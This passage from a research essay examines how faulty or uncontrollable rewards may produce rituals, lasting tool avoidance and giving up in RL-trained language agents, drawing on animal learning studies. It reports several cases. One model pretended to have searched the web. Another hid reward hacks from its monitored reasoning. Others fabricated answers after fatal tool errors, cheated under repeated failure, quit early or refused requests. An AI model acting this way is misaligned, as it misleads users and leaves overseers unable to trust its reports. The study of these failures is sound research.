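The duplicate diary entries are among the closest known examples of a ritual in a trained language agent. The model may have generalised from sending messages to the similar action of writing diary entries. Or the rollouts with the most messages may also have contained the most diary entries, in which case GRPO's shared credit would have reinforced both. The data come from a single successful run, so they cannot distinguish these explanations or rule out random drift.

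*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar spread in the language of OpenAI's own models, which had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The mentions were most frequent in an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

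The playful instructions explained part of the difference, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. It compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with those words.

That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. Reusing the models' outputs as training examples could spread the habit without further reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins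 more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality.

Creature words don't make an answer more accurate, though some users may have enjoyed them. With the Nerdy prompt, the scoring system happened to favour these words, so the reward was misdirected. Without the prompt, that reward gave them no advantage, so their spread there is closer to a ritual. OpenAI's comparison of the two conditions is good evidence that the habit transferred, but it does not prove that every other reward was unaffected by mentions of goblins.

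A training bug led to another useless step in GPT-5.1. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI explains that the bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this accounted for most of its deceptive behaviour after release. Environment faults are worrying because they can leave pointless steps like this in a finished product. But the bug rewarded this step, so the model was following a misdirected reward rather than learning from accidental pairings.

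### A wrong label and two answers

A wrong label can teach a model an answer that its own reasoning contradicts. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. In the published example, the model is working out the area of a triangle. The correct area is 24, but the training label was wrong, and the model had received more reward for answering 48. It repeatedly calculates 24 and then writes 48, at one point suggesting that a demon has possessed it. It finally derives 24 again but answers 48.

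Anthropic's analysis of internal activity suggested that the model had memorised the wrong answer, 48. The researchers traced this answer to an internal feature that promoted 48 and was already active while the model read the problem.

The answer of 48 is wrong but not superstitious, because it earned more reward in training. The switching is harder to classify. Anthropic does not report that it earned more reward, and it may be a side effect of the conflict between a memorised answer and a correct calculation. The switching does show that a model can keep producing an output that contradicts its written reasoning, so a model's sensible explanation is weak evidence that its behaviour is sensible.

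In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts. That is around 70% less often than during the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model. Wrong labels do not explain every case. Some cases involved variable names in code rather than answers to problems, so Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. The model usually recovered but occasionally submitted an empty answer. Anthropic does not expect the behaviour to be common in ordinary use.

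### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained language agents while faults occurred regardless of the agents' actions, and then measured whether the agents developed rituals. The experiments on random reward come closest, but Shao and colleagues tracked writing Python code, a habit the models already had.

A suitable experiment could adapt the yoked control from animal research. One set of agents would train normally in an environment without faults. Each yoked agent would attempt the same tasks but receive the rewards earned by a partner from the first set, shuffled at random within each group of rollouts. Both agents' updates would use the same set of advantages, but the yoked agent's actions would not affect which rollout received which advantage. A third set of agents could train with a more realistic fault, such as random crashes that make 16% of rollouts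 fail, to match the rate of sandbox failures in the KwaiKAT Team's audit.

Some of the faults should be visible to the agent, and others should affect only the final grade. An agent can react sensibly to an error message, and without this comparison that reaction could look like a learned ritual.

Before training began, the researchers would also have to choose which steps to count, such as listing the same directory twice, rereading an unchanged file or repeating a stock phrase. They would need to record how often the original model took each step and check in a sound environment that removing the step did not reduce success.

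How much the runs differ from each other would be a better measure of the result than average frequency. Random drift has no preferred direction, so the average could stay flat even if most agents had acquired strong habits. The baseline for comparison is the variation among normally trained agents, whose useless steps also drift. If the model's existing tendencies were the main cause, most runs would move in the same direction. Comparing runs with and without clipping would help show whether clipping contributes to that shared movement.

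Measuring how much runs differ requires many runs. With normally distributed results, an estimate of the standard deviation from eight runs has a standard error of about 27%, and with 20 runs it is still about 16%. This would be expensive with large agents. Yan, Yu and colleagues put the cost of their Diplomacy training at about $30,000. A small model on short tasks would be much cheaper. The runs in *Spurious Tool Use* needed only 30 training steps on four graphics processors.

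## How one undeserved failure can become lasting avoidance

An agent keeps getting evidence about its rituals, but not about the actions it avoids. If it always lists a directory twice and that step begins to cause failures, the failures will lower its reward. But if it stopped using a search tool because of crashes, its later rollouts contain no sign that the crashes had nothing to do with the tool, or that someone has since repaired the server.

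### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's joke about a cat that burns itself on a stove and afterwards stays off cold stoves too. They proposed that learning from experience can explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which is usually attributed to cautious traits. A learner that repeats whatever worked collects little further evidence about whatever went badly at first, so it can become cautious through learning alone.

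Suppose an agent can find bugs in two ways (the numbers here are invented). Reading files one by one succeeds 50% of the time, which the agent knows from long experience. A new search tool succeeds 70% of the time, which the agent doesn't know. It keeps using the tool unless the share of its attempts that have succeeded falls below half. If that happens, it goes back to reading files and never returns to the tool, because the tool's record can't improve while it is unused.

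The first attempt fails 30% of the time, and that one failure is enough to end the trial. Other agents succeed at first, but their failures later outnumber their successes. By a standard result for random walks, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. So about 43% of all the agents abandon the better method for good, although they recorded every result correctly.

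By contrast, an agent that overrates a tool corrects the mistake, because it keeps using the tool and sees more results. If the tool succeeds only 30% of the time, every agent eventually drops it, after 2.5 attempts on average. An agent that underrates a tool stops using it too soon to correct the mistake. Beliefs therefore end up biased even though the individual results are not. Across many agents, the average estimate for the 70% tool settles at about 45%.

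An unrelated crash raises the chance of abandoning the tool most when it happens early. A crash that spoils the first attempt raises it from 43% to 100%, while one that spoils the eleventh, after seven successes in ten attempts, raises it only from 1.4% to 3.4%.

The effect can also look like a dislike of risk. A method that always earned a partial reward of 0.6 would stay above the agent's threshold of 0.5, so the agent would never drop it, even though the search tool earns 0.7 on average.

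Few real learners abandon an option so completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose an option less often once they believe it is inferior. The bias remains because a learner corrects an underestimate more slowly when it takes fewer samples. This version is closer to a language model, whose policy nearly always gives a disfavoured action some probability.

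### How slowly a policy update recovers

Policy-gradient training adjusts probabilities without recording each tool's success rate, but it also learns little about actions it rarely samples. In the two-action model used earlier, one update corrects the logit by an average of $h\,p(1-p)\,\Delta P$, where $p$ is the probability of the action, $h$ the learning rate and $\Delta P$ the contingency. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, so the correction is about 25 times weaker once the agent has almost stopped choosing the action. A given change in the logit also moves $p$ about 25 times less there, so the probability recovers roughly 640 times more slowly at first.

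If the policy follows the average correction exactly, the number of updates it needs to climb from $p$ back to 50% is approximately

$$\frac{1}{h\,\Delta P}\left[2\ln\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{1-p}{p} - \frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The table uses $h = 0.1$ and a contingency of 0.10, which is the working search tool's advantage in the earlier example of faults that affect one tool.

| Probability of using the tool | Strength of correction, relative to 50% | Groups of eight that contain the tool | Average updates to return to 50% |
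|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 57.0% | 1,300 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 7.7% | 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.8% | 101,000 |

The ratios matter more than the absolute numbers, because real learning rates are very different. When the action is rare, a tenfold drop in its probability makes recovery take nearly ten times as long.

Under GRPO, the correction happens rarely, because it requires a group in which at least one rollout takes the action. At $p = 0.01$, the chance of this in a group of eight rollouts is $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every rollout makes the same choice. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so in this simplified model those groups leave the action's logit unchanged.

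With so few results, a single crash can matter. Suppose the tool succeeds 80% of the time and the alternative 70%, and exactly one rollout in a group of eight uses the tool. That rollout's advantage averages about +0.59 if it succeeds and about −1.37 if it fails, because a failure is further from the group's mean when most of the group passes. Over five such uses, the expected four successes and one failure total about +0.98. If an unrelated crash turns one success into a failure, the total becomes about −0.98, and the five uses together make the agent less likely to use the tool. At a tool-use probability of $p = 0.01$, an agent needs about 500 rollouts to use the tool five times.

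Random crashes also hit rollouts that don't use the tool, so on average they favour neither method. But the tool's average is noisier because it comes from five results, compared with hundreds for the alternative. If the reward varies as much as a coin toss, a contingency of 0.10 needs about 100 rollouts to outweigh one standard deviation of random drift when the probability of using the tool is $p = 0.5$, and about 2,500 when $p = 0.01$.

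One failure rarely causes lasting avoidance in this model, because each update is small. With $h = 0.1$, a typical failure in a group of eight lowers $p$ only from 1% to about 0.98%. Lasting avoidance would take a run of bad luck or a sustained outage. Suppose the tool's server goes down, so every rollout that uses the tool fails while the alternative still succeeds 70% of the time. The contingency is then −0.70, and $p$ falls from 50% to 1% in about 1,500 updates. After the repair, the contingency is +0.10, and $p$ takes 10,800 updates to return to 50%, seven times as long. The factor $p(1-p)$ slows the fall and the return equally, so the return takes longer only because the tool's real advantage is smaller than its disadvantage during the outage.

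The same symmetry makes rituals and avoidance less different. A harmful ritual at $p = 0.99$ receives the same weak average correction as a helpful action at $p = 0.01$, and in most groups of eight, every rollout includes the ritual. PPO's average correction is equally weak, but it is steadier for a ritual that begins to cause failures. PPO's baseline still reflects the earlier successes, so each failed rollout lowers the ritual's probability a little. By contrast, the probability of using a repaired tool cannot start to recover until the agent happens to use it.

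Large training runs make total avoidance less likely. A batch of 10,000 rollouts contains about 100 uses of an action at $p = 0.01$, and all the rollouts update the same weights. But if the tool helps on only one task in a hundred, only about one of those uses would be informative. All of this follows from the mathematics of a two-action policy, and we would need experiments to learn how far it applies to language models.

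### Dogs and rats that kept avoiding

The best-known evidence that avoidance can outlast its cause comes from dogs. *Avoidance learning*, a review by Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), describes an experiment that Solomon, Kamin and Wynne published in 1953. The researchers paired a buzzer with electric shocks, and the dogs learned to jump over a barrier when the buzzer sounded. The researchers then stopped the shocks for good but kept sounding the buzzer, and the dogs continued to jump for a long time.

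A dog that jumps promptly when the buzzer sounds gets no shock, whether or not the shocks have stopped, so only a dog that stays put can discover the change. A dog that jumps promptly on 95% of trials stays put once in 20 trials on average, and one that jumps promptly on 99% stays put once in 100.

The experiment counted against the psychologist Orval Mowrer's influential theory that fear drives avoidance and relief from fear rewards it. Repeating the buzzer without shock normally reduces fear, so if Mowrer was right, the jumping should have faded too. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that fear sometimes maintains avoidance but isn't always necessary. This makes the comparison with language models somewhat easier, since a model doesn't need to have anything like fear for it to hold.

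Once the shocks had stopped, jumping was also a ritual. When an animal has only two options, always choosing one is the same habit as never choosing the other. When an agent stops using a tool, its behavior is more like passive avoidance. In a standard passive avoidance experiment, a rat starts in a brightly lit compartment next to a dark one, which rats prefer. It receives a shock if it enters the dark compartment, and in later trials it often stays in the light.

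Murray Sidman showed that avoidance does not require a warning signal. In his procedure, free-operant avoidance, rats received shocks at fixed intervals, but each lever press postponed the next shock. The rats learned to press. Krypotos and colleagues discuss the possibility that the passage of time acted as a warning. Suppose each press delays the shock by 20 seconds and a rat presses every 15 seconds. The rat receives no shocks, and it would still receive none if the experimenter turned the shocks off. It could detect the difference only by waiting more than 20 seconds between presses.

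A lack of information only partly explains why avoidance lasts. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* discusses Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain researchers use to study anxiety. Once well trained, these rats avoid almost every shock, so they have little chance to notice when the shocks stop, and they keep responding. But in one experiment they responded less by the end of each session without shocks, so they must have learned something from the absence of shocks, yet they avoided again on the first trial of the next session. Housing the rats in pairs to reduce their anxiety made avoidance decline faster within a session but did not remove the response on the first trial.

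*Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* compares Wistar-Kyoto rats with Sprague Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain. When the shocks stopped, the Sprague Dawley rats soon took longer to respond, while the Wistar-Kyoto rats kept responding during the warning signal for several sessions. The Sprague Dawley rats had also avoided fewer shocks during training, so they had more opportunities to notice the change. This fits the idea that successful avoidance keeps animals from noticing that the shocks have stopped, although the strains differ in other ways too.

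A more direct test found no effect. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, one group of rats could avoid shocks by standing on a platform, and a second group served as yoked controls. When the shocks stopped, both groups learned this about equally well. However, training lasted only two days, and by the end the rats that could avoid shocks were on the platform for only 70–75% of the signal. Longer training might have produced more persistent avoiders, according to the paper.

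In all these experiments, the animals' responses prevented shocks during training. The experiments are therefore evidence about how long avoidance lasts after conditions change, but not about whether failures unrelated to the animals' actions can start it. Shocks are also painful, unlike a reward of zero, which is only a number used in the learning update.

Avoidance can spread to things that never caused harm. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Augustson and Dougher in which people learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary categories. One symbol was then paired with electric shocks, and one from the other category was shown without them. When participants could press a button to prevent shocks, they also pressed more often for other symbols in the same category as the shock-paired one, although those symbols had never come with a shock. Training that discourages a language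 model from using one unreliable tool might similarly discourage it from using others with similar names or descriptions, because its use of every tool depends on the same weights, but this is only an analogy for now.

### Agents that stop seeking information

Language agents can learn to gather too little information even when their environment works correctly. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that begin with incomplete information. In one task, the agent reads a short medical case, questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis or other answer from a list. The reward depends only on the final answer.

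Reward rose during training, but the number of new medical facts the agent obtained per question stayed level or fell. To see how much the agent relied on the patient's answers, Zou and colleagues replaced every answer with "Unknown".

| Agent | Score with real replies | Score with "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

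Without the replies, the untrained agent lost about 26% of its score and the trained agent only 9%. The trained agent also stuck to its first judgement more often. Its smaller loss could partly reflect an improvement, since an agent that understands the initial description better has less need to ask questions. But the quality of its questions did not improve, so better understanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

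Zou and colleagues attribute the problem to two skills that depend on each other. A good question leads to reward only if the agent uses the answer, and the agent can learn to use answers only if its questions produce useful ones. To test the first link, they kept the questions fixed and had a set rule or a stronger model interpret the replies. More informative questions were then associated with higher reward much more consistently than when the agent interpreted the replies itself.

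They also derive a limit on how fast the agent can escape. Let $I$ measure how informative its questions are and $C$ how well it uses the answers. When both are low, and under several simplifying assumptions, the most that one update with learning rate $h$ can improve them is approximately

$$\Delta I \le h\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le h\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. If the agent hardly uses the answers, training can hardly improve its questions. This resembles the effect of $p(1-p)$, because in both cases the correction shrinks along with the ability or behaviour it needs to restore. Sampling several attempts at the same task did not solve the problem, which also appeared under GRPO.

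A customer-service task is a closer example of tool avoidance. To fix a telephone fault, the agent could need to use its own tools or guide a simulated customer through a repair. Under ordinary PPO, the agent came to rely more on the customer and less on its own tools. By about step 60, most of its successes came from customer repairs, and it still struggled with faults that required its own tools. When Zou and colleagues adjusted the advantages of individual steps to give useful ones more credit, the agent used its tools more. Its average reward over the same 70 training steps reached 0.50, compared with 0.20 without the adjustment.

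These agents had working tools and accurate rewards. When an agent ignores the answers, asking a question has little effect on its reward, so avoiding questions suits its current abilities. By contrast, an agent that avoids a tool because of unrelated crashes would benefit from using the tool immediately. Either policy may remain stuck because it produces too few successful examples of the behaviour it lacks.

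### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google has reported a clearer case of training that suppressed a behaviour. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures describe the same solutions, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned in the reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly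 constant, which is good evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline in mentions.

This reward did depend on the model's actions, because pressure on the reasoning ties reward to what the model writes. Leaving out mentions of shortcuts probably protected the model's score, whereas avoiding a useful tool after random crashes would protect nothing and make an agent worse at its task. The silence about shortcuts mainly hurts the people who read the reasoning to check on the model.

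The hot stove effect could still apply after such training. Once a model almost never mentions its shortcuts, nearly all its rollouts would score the same with or without the pressure, so removing the pressure might change little. Continuing Google's run without pressure on the reasoning would show whether the mentions return.

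## Learned helplessness and giving up under uncontrollable failure

Uncontrollable failure might make an agent stop trying, even in new situations where its actions would work. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. It is broader than a superstition such as avoiding a search tool, which still leaves the agent other ways to look for a bug. The evidence for learned helplessness in animals is strong, although its discoverers have reversed their view of what the animals learn. Researchers have seen language models give up too early and carry on when they should stop, but no experiment has traced either behaviour to uncontrollable failure in training.

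### Three groups of dogs

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, compared three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Each dog could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head, and all eight learned to do so. Dogs in the yoked group received 64 shocks in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average shock on that trial. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

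A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began. A dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping over the barrier. If it did not jump within 60 seconds of the lights dimming, the trial ended.

| Group | Average time to jump | Failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
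| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The researchers tested the six worst-affected yoked dogs again a week later, and five of them failed all ten trials.

The escape group allowed the experiment to separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of the shocks themselves. These dogs received the same amount of shock on average as the yoked dogs, but later escaped as well as dogs that had received none, so pain, exhaustion or injury probably does not explain the yoked dogs' passivity. The researchers excluded two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which could have made the escape group look better than it was. When they later tested one of the two in the box, it escaped normally.

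Later work with rats confirms the need to compare uncontrollable shock with controllable shock. According to Baratta and colleagues, shocked rats lose some of their preference for sugar water, run less and release stress hormones, and being able to end the shocks does not reduce these effects. Researchers who compared uncontrollable shock only with no shock could easily attribute these effects to lack of control.

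### People and loud noise

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, ran a similar experiment with 96 students. Two groups were told that they could do something to stop a loud tone, then heard 30 bursts of it. Pressing a button stopped the tone for one group and did nothing for the other. A third group skipped this stage. All the students then tried to stop the tone by sliding a knob, which they had to move to the left on one trial and to the right on the next.

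Students who had been unable to stop the tone failed on more than half of the 18 trials. The failure rate was 13% for those who had been able to stop it and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

Hiroto did not yoke the groups, so their exposure to the noise was not equal. Students without control heard the full five seconds of every burst, about 150 seconds in total, while those with control heard an average of 1.4 seconds per burst, about 42 seconds in total. Both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which suggests that the extra noise wasn't responsible for the helplessness, but similar ratings are weaker evidence of this than equal exposure would have been.

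Hiroto also varied the students' expectations. Before the second stage, he told half of them that success depended on skill and the other half that it was a guessing game. Those told it was a guessing game responded more slowly, whatever had happened to them in the first stage.

The effect can also transfer between different tasks. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people who had worked on insoluble problems later failed to escape noise, and that people who had heard inescapable noise later failed to solve anagrams. This transfer distinguishes helplessness from an avoidance habit, because someone who had only learned to avoid a useless button would have no reason to do worse at anagrams.

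Lack of control is hard to separate from lack of success, because people without control also see their efforts fail. But a person may also be able to influence a complicated system and still rarely get the result they want. Hew and Bramley therefore varied controllability and the frequency of reward separately in *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026). The same distinction applies in agent training, where an agent may rarely earn reward because the task is hard, or because the task is broken and the agent's actions don't affect the reward.

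### What the dogs might have learned

In Seligman and Maier's explanation, a yoked dog first struggles, then learns that the shock is equally likely to end whether or not it acts, which means that every action has a contingency of zero. The dog loses its reason to act, and when it is shocked in a new place, it expects its actions to make no difference there either.

They also proposed that this expectation makes it harder to learn from new evidence. Some yoked dogs jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then went back to enduring it. The hot stove effect cannot explain this, because it depends on the learner never seeing that an action works, and these dogs had seen that jumping ended the shock.

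Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, review the rival explanations. One of the most important is learned inactivity, a version of Skinner's account of superstition. A dog might happen to be still when a shock ends, so the relief would reinforce stillness, and the dog would later stay still instead of jumping to escape. However, the effect also appeared in dogs that were paralysed by a drug during the first shocks. This is good evidence that the dogs had not learned a movement that interfered with jumping, but it is weaker evidence against reinforced stillness, because a paralysed dog is motionless whenever a shock ends.

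Two other explanations fit the results poorly. If the yoked dogs had grown used to shock, the escape group should have too. If shocks had accidentally punished movement, they should have done so in both groups, because shocks began without warning in each.

The original theory had more trouble explaining how long the effects last. Baratta and colleagues note that the effects of inescapable shock usually last only two or three days, and it is unclear why a learned expectation should disappear so quickly. The dogs that failed again after a week are an exception, but they had also failed in the box the day after the first shocks.

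### The reversal of 2016

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. They concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, not a learned one, and that animals can learn that they have control.

The evidence comes mainly from rats that receive shocks to the tail. Some can end each shock by turning a wheel, while their yoked partners receive identical shocks that they cannot end. Baratta and colleagues describe how uncontrollable shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. These neurons then stay unusually sensitive for two or three days, which explains why the behavioural effects last that long. Blocking their activity prevents the later passivity, and activating them with drugs produces it without any shock.

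When a rat can end the shocks, its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the brainstem response. Learning that it has control also changes how the rat's prefrontal cortex responds to later stress, so the protection can last. This fits earlier findings in dogs. Seligman and Maier reported that dogs did better if they had control before the inescapable shocks. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) found that dogs also did better if researchers later forced them to make the escape response.

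*The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021) reports some similar evidence from people. Participants avoided a new unpleasant cue less after repeated experiences they could not control. Having control in a later situation restored their avoidance, more so in people with stronger activity in part of the prefrontal cortex.

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) questions whether the evidence for the reversal is sufficient. The rat experiments show that the brainstem response is enough to cause passivity, but they do not rule out learning about lack of control as well, particularly in people, who can have trouble escaping noise after working on insoluble problems.

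The revision weakens the analogy with language models. If passivity is an inborn reaction to prolonged stress, there is no obvious reason to expect it in a model. The theory's idea that a learner needs experience of control to discover that its actions matter might still apply.

### Inferring control from earlier situations

In a 2009 paper, Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan developed a Bayesian account of that idea that doesn't refer to stress or brain regions. An agent enters a new situation with a prior belief, based on earlier situations, about how much control it has, and this belief affects whether exploring seems worthwhile. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan give a simple version in *Psychiatry*, where control means that repeating an action tends to repeat its outcome.

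Suppose an agent has chosen action $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times and received reward $r$ on $N(r,a)$ of them. It predicts the next reward as

$$P(r \mid a) = \frac{\alpha\,B(r) + N(r,a)}{\alpha + N(a)}$$

Here $B(r)$ is what the agent expected before trying the action, and $\alpha$ measures how unreliable it believes outcomes to be. The agent expects past results to repeat if $\alpha$ is close to zero, but experience hardly changes its predictions if $\alpha$ is large.

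Huys and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines that pay from 1 to 5. The agent has played the blue machine five times and received 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. It has never tried the orange machine and considers all five payouts equally likely, so it expects 3. The table shows the expected total when two plays remain, assuming the agent makes the best choice on the second.

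| Belief about outcomes | Try the new machine first | Play the familiar machine first |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ($\alpha$ near 0) | 6.72 | 6.40 |
| Unreliable ($\alpha = 10$) | 6.09 | 6.14 |

An agent that believes outcomes are reliable should explore, because if the new machine pays 5, it can expect another 5. If it believes outcomes are unreliable, it has little to gain from finding a good payout, since with $\alpha = 10$, a payout of 5 raises its estimate for the new machine only from 3 to 3.18. The yoked dogs that escaped once and then stopped trying behaved similarly, since a learner that expects no control treats a success as luck.

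Helplessness, on this account, also differs from avoidance. An agent that avoids one action because it estimates that action's value to be low may still be optimistic about others. A helpless agent estimates that none of its actions matter much, so it may not explore even those it has never tried.

Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy people and 15 people with depression, who chose between slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The machines were unreliable in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected less control, especially in the second half, after they had used the unreliable machines. The samples were small, and only the healthy participants were paid based on their results, so the two groups may have differed in how hard they tried.

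Huys and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is an imperfect measure of control. If every action leads to the same outcome, as when a grader always fails the agent, outcomes are perfectly reliable but the agent has no control. A better measure would compare the outcomes of different actions, as contingency does.

A language model could make a similar inference within a single rollout if it read several error messages and concluded that the environment was broken. Training could also change its weights so that it begins new tasks expecting failure. But GRPO does not calculate how controllable an environment is. Although 64 uncontrollable shocks change how a yoked dog behaves, a group of rollouts that all receive zero reward does not change the model's weights.

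### Reports of models giving up

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) borrows the idea of helplessness to describe refusals. In one 86-turn conversation, a model readily analysed outside companies and institutions but repeatedly declined similar requests about its own provider, for example by saying that the function was unavailable. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and suggests that training with human feedback makes models withhold answers they could give.

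Lee's study cannot show that uncontrollability caused the model's behavior. Lee examined one conversation with one model, had no comparison model with different training, and offers helplessness as an analogy rather than a causal claim. In Lee's formula, refusal becomes more likely when "alignment pressure" exceeds the model's "competence", but Lee infers both quantities from that same conversation, so the formula does not test the explanation.

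The proposed cause also differs from that of helplessness. If training penalised certain answers, refusing was an effective way to avoid the penalty, so the model's actions did affect its reward. Helplessness should also spread to other tasks, but this model performed normally on other subjects. The pattern is closer to avoidance of one topic, and it may reflect a deliberate policy.

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of giving up. It is a benchmark of 47 tasks with more than 300 tools, in which agents send messages, shop and trade stocks in simulated applications, and some tool calls fail at random. Li and colleagues found that models often treated a temporary error as final and abandoned the task when they could have tried again or used another tool. The researchers call this "strategic defeatism" and say it was especially prominent in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.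 The table compares GPT-5.1 with the best model in the test and with human volunteers.

| Participant | Tasks solved | Successful tool calls per task | Failed tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 2.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 10.23 | 0.68 |
| Humans | 94% | 10.11 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.1 stopped early, but errors can explain only part of its low score. It averaged 0.31 failed calls per task, so at most 31% of its attempts included one, yet it failed 81% of the tasks. If that average includes the temporary errors, the model failed at least half of all the tasks without encountering a failed call. Li and colleagues also found that overconfidence was more widespread than defeatism. For example, agents checked out a shopping cart without noticing that it already contained other items.

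The benchmark tested finished models, so it does not show why they gave up. They might have learned to give up in broken environments, copied the behavior from human text, or learned from human feedback that a polite apology is acceptable. They could also have inferred from an error within a single task that trying again would not help, which would be reasonable but was mistaken here. To call the behavior learned helplessness, researchers would need to compare models whose training differed only in whether their actions controlled the outcome, as in a yoked experiment.

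### Agents that finish regardless

Other agents have the opposite problem. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places and perform calculations with tools. They trained one version with GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They then tested both on tasks where a necessary tool failed with a fatal error and had no substitute. The correct response was to say that the task was impossible.

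The fine-tuned agent typically ignored the error and answered as if the tool had worked. The GRPO agent usually recognised the error, for instance by writing that the tool did not seem to be available, but then made up an answer instead of stopping.

Lv and colleagues blame rewards that assume every task is solvable. Their results for the fine-tuned agent are consistent with this, though they did not test it by changing the GRPO agent's rewards. The original model declined 12.2% of the impossible tasks. After fine-tuning on successful examples, it declined at most 0.3%. When they changed some of the examples to include unexpected tool results, fatal errors and altered tool names, it declined at least 97.8%. With only the fatal-error examples added, it declined 99.2%.

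The GRPO agent switched tools immediately when a tool's reply told it to use a different one. When a tool returned nothing, however, both agents became worse at finding an alternative as training continued. This loss of exploration arose in an environment where the tools had worked, so uncontrollable failure did not cause it.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers a broader explanation for why models persist when they are stuck. A person can go back to whoever assigned the work, but many training environments may have no simulated user to tell. If a model earns reward only by passing the grader, admitting failure earns nothing, so the model learns to keep going, and possibly to cheat.

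The essay argues that adding a few impossible tasks might not be enough. If a developer rewards the model for reporting that a file or project is missing, the model may learn to admit failure only on short tasks, because it can discover these problems in a few steps. Even if it admitted failure on long tasks at first, training on long tasks that never reward such a report would remove the habit. The essay has no direct evidence about how companies simulate users, but its argument fits Lv and colleagues' results.

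The essay also cites Anthropic research on internal activity that works like an emotion. When tests fail repeatedly, a pattern resembling desperation becomes active in the model and makes cheating more likely. If so, prolonged failure can push a model towards riskier action, which is nearly the opposite of the default response that Maier and Seligman describe in animals.

### When training would favour giving up

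When nothing the agent does on a broken task earns reward, quitting and working score the same, so training favours neither and either can result. Training can favour quitting only if quitting avoids some penalty or earns reward of its own.

Under GRPO, even a tiny penalty for working can be enough to teach a model to give up, because normalisation magnifies it, as in the earlier example of a length penalty on a useless paragraph. Suppose that in each group of eight rollouts, four quit immediately and four work on the task, and that those that work receive a length penalty of 0.01. The table compares an impossible task with two sound ones.

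| Task | Average reward for working | Average advantage for working, mean subtracted only | Average advantage for working under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 50% success | 0.49 | +0.245 | +0.5 |
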